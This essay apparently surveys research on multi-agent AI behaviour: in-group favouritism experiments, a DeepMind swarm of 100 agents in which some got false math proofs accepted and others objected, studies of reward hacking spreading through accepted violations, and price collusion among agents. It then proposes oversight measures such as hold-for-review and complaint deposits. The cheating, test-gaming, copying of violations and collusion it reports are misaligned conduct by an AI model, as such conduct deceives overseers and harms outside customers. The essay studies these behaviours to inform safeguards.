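Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus those it gave to the other group's. In twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, the group label alone had a large effect when agents could not keep points for themselves. When they could, the median effect among these twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2. Ten rounds of shared history then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models. Agents also favoured strangers with their own group's label.

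To find out what agents had learned from this history, Chen replaced it with invented ones. The table shows the resulting favouritism when giving was costly and the labels were hidden:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
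| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most models copied the behaviour they had seen, even when their own group had favoured the other one. When GPT-6 Astra created its own history, it split the points equally in the first round and continued to do so after the other copies did the same. When it was given a history of favouritism, it showed favouritism too. A test that uses only copies of one model can therefore miss a bias that the model would pick up when grouped with other models. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own.

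An individual's record could outweigh group membership. When the candidate from an agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the outsider had been generous, the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured their own group, but the eleven stronger ones favoured the outsider. That preference protects outsiders only if they have had the chance to build a good record.

The prompt's wording also mattered. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to about zero, although nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. These results are evidence against AIs having a fixed loyalty to their own kind, at least in this task. A few rounds of favouritism may be enough to establish it as a norm, since the effect on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna reached its full size after two.

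### A hundred agents and 71 problems

In a Google DeepMind experiment, some agents in a group broke a rule and others objected. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. Their prompt forbade cheating and said that the organisers would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

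Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, that the agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems after about an hour when one of them found a way to get false proofs accepted. The agents "solved" the other 34 in the next 27 minutes. Nine percent of the agents cheated readily, 5% cheated after hesitating, 24% refused and objected, and the remaining 62% never noticed what was happening.

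The setting was a social dilemma. Everyone benefited from a library of genuine proofs, but the system permanently credited each problem to the first agent whose proof passed, so an honest agent could work hard on a problem and then lose it to a false proof. Every accepted proof also went into the library, where other agents could learn from it. Some agents that had hesitated concluded from the accepted false proofs that the threat in the prompt was a bluff.

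*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which some agents objected to others' cheating, although nobody had told them to report violations. They warned others, filed complaints, proposed repairs to the system and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. But they couldn't remove a false proof, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody monitored the complaints while the experiment was running.

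The objectors had noticed the violations and outnumbered the rule-breakers, but they could not deter anyone because the penalty was zero. Some stopped working in protest, which only left more of the problems to the rule-breakers, whereas loners in the optional public goods game help cooperation to recover.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the exact percentages come from copies of one model in one environment. At least one objector guessed that the experiment was testing how agents respond to an opportunity to cheat, and such a guess could encourage an agent to object.

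### Once a violation has been accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) helps to explain why the rule-breaking spread so quickly and the warnings had so little effect. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by breaking a rule in its instructions, but it could instead submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

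In one experiment, he varied how many teammates' violations an agent could see in a shared record with the label "accepted". The table shows how many agents then broke the rule themselves:

| Model | No violations | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted violation. This may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

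Agents seem to treat the acceptance of a violation as permission to copy it. In a further experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, 96% of agents copied an accepted violation, but only 68% did so when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender. Permission can't be the whole explanation, because agents that see a violation also learn a method that works. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 violations, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still broke the rule. A sanction may therefore deter the offender but still teach other agents how to break the rule if the violation stays visible.

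Warnings worked much better before a violation was accepted than after. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents broke the rule when the record didn't label the violation, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, a single violator led 61 of 80 agents to break the rule when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The DeepMind objectors had the harder task because the system accepted the false proofs before anyone could object.

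A violation doesn't always spread. Vaid tested networks of 256 agents in which one agent always broke the rule and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents breaking the rule reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the other 3,055 agents broke the rule.

### Cooperation or collusion?

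An agent that joins in breaking a rule may be following its group's norm, and may even make sacrifices to do so. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports that in 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to help a group of agents. Such agents are cooperators in the strict sense, whether or not outsiders should welcome what they do.

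Inspecting agents one at a time may not reveal the difference. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three multi-agent incidents that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. In the pricing example, each high price might look like an ordinary business decision. The agents' payoffs don't reveal the difference either, because they are the same as for five assistants that restrain their use of a shared service.

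Counting the people outside the group isn't enough to identify collusion. With the customers included, full cooperation in the pricing example produces a net loss of 25 tokens, but cooperation can also harm outsiders without being collusive. A team of agents that does better work will take customers from its rivals, and nobody would want to stop it for that reason. Agents that fix prices, however, deprive customers of the competition that the law usually entitles them to. Deciding whether cooperation is collusion therefore requires a view of what the agents owe to whom, which a payoff table doesn't contain.

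Secrecy is a useful warning sign that a norm is harmful, but it isn't a reliable test. The false proofs in the DeepMind experiment were in a library that every agent could read, and a team of agents may have good reasons to keep a client's business confidential. Approval by the agents' own users isn't reliable either, because the five shop owners might welcome the high prices. The people who bear the loss need to be able to find out about the norm and challenge it.

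### Who should set the sanctions?

Agents inside a group can easily notice violations, and the DeepMind objectors did so faster than any person. That is a reason to let agents punish violations, but they would enforce their group's norm, whatever it was. In the pricing example, they would punish the agent that cut its price.

Chen provides some evidence that language models follow the group's judgement in this way. When agents learned that a member of their group had cheated, almost all of them gave up a point to disavow that member publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that disavowed the cheater fell by between 56 and 81 percentage points on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3. The group's judgement could also help when some members had mistreated an agent. On fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, a public reprimand from the other members restored the agent's attachment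 to the group better than an apology or repayment did. So a group that already has a good norm can probably do much of its own enforcement, but one with a bad norm will excuse conduct that outsiders need it to stop.

A platform operator can impose penalties from outside the group, but it may share the group's interests. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale earns more when prices are high. Rules against harming outsiders therefore have to come from someone who answers to those outsiders, such as a legislature or a regulator. The operator can enforce these rules and the agents can report violations, as long as the reports go to someone with no stake in the group's earnings.

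Such an overseer may be too slow. The remaining problems in the DeepMind experiment were gone in 27 minutes, so a penalty the next morning would have prevented none of the copying. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, deliver warnings to the team before acceptance, and let honest agents reverse an acceptance.

An operator could combine speed with outside judgement by letting any agent put a disputed result on hold until someone independent has reviewed it. In the running example, the system would hold back a suspected defector's 34 tokens. An innocent agent would lose only some time, whereas a mistaken fine or expulsion could cost it much more. Agents might still file false complaints to delay a rival. A deposit that the complainant forfeits if the reviewer rejects the complaint would discourage this when

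deposit × chance of rejection > gain from the delay

If an agent gains 2 tokens by delaying a rival with a false complaint and the reviewer rejects 80% of false complaints, the deposit has to exceed 2.5 tokens to make them unprofitable. It should not be much larger, because honest agents would also hesitate to complain.

Paglieri and colleagues call for graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts, which is close to the position paper's demand that sanctions be proportionate and reversible. As The Next Web explains, they draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources, which also holds that participants should help make the rules. For AI agents, it isn't obvious who the participants are. The fishers or farmers who make rules for a shared resource usually live with the consequences, while an AI agent's mistakes and collusion mostly affect its user and other people.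 If the right to make rules belongs to those who bear the consequences, it belongs to users and the affected public, even where agents do most of the monitoring.
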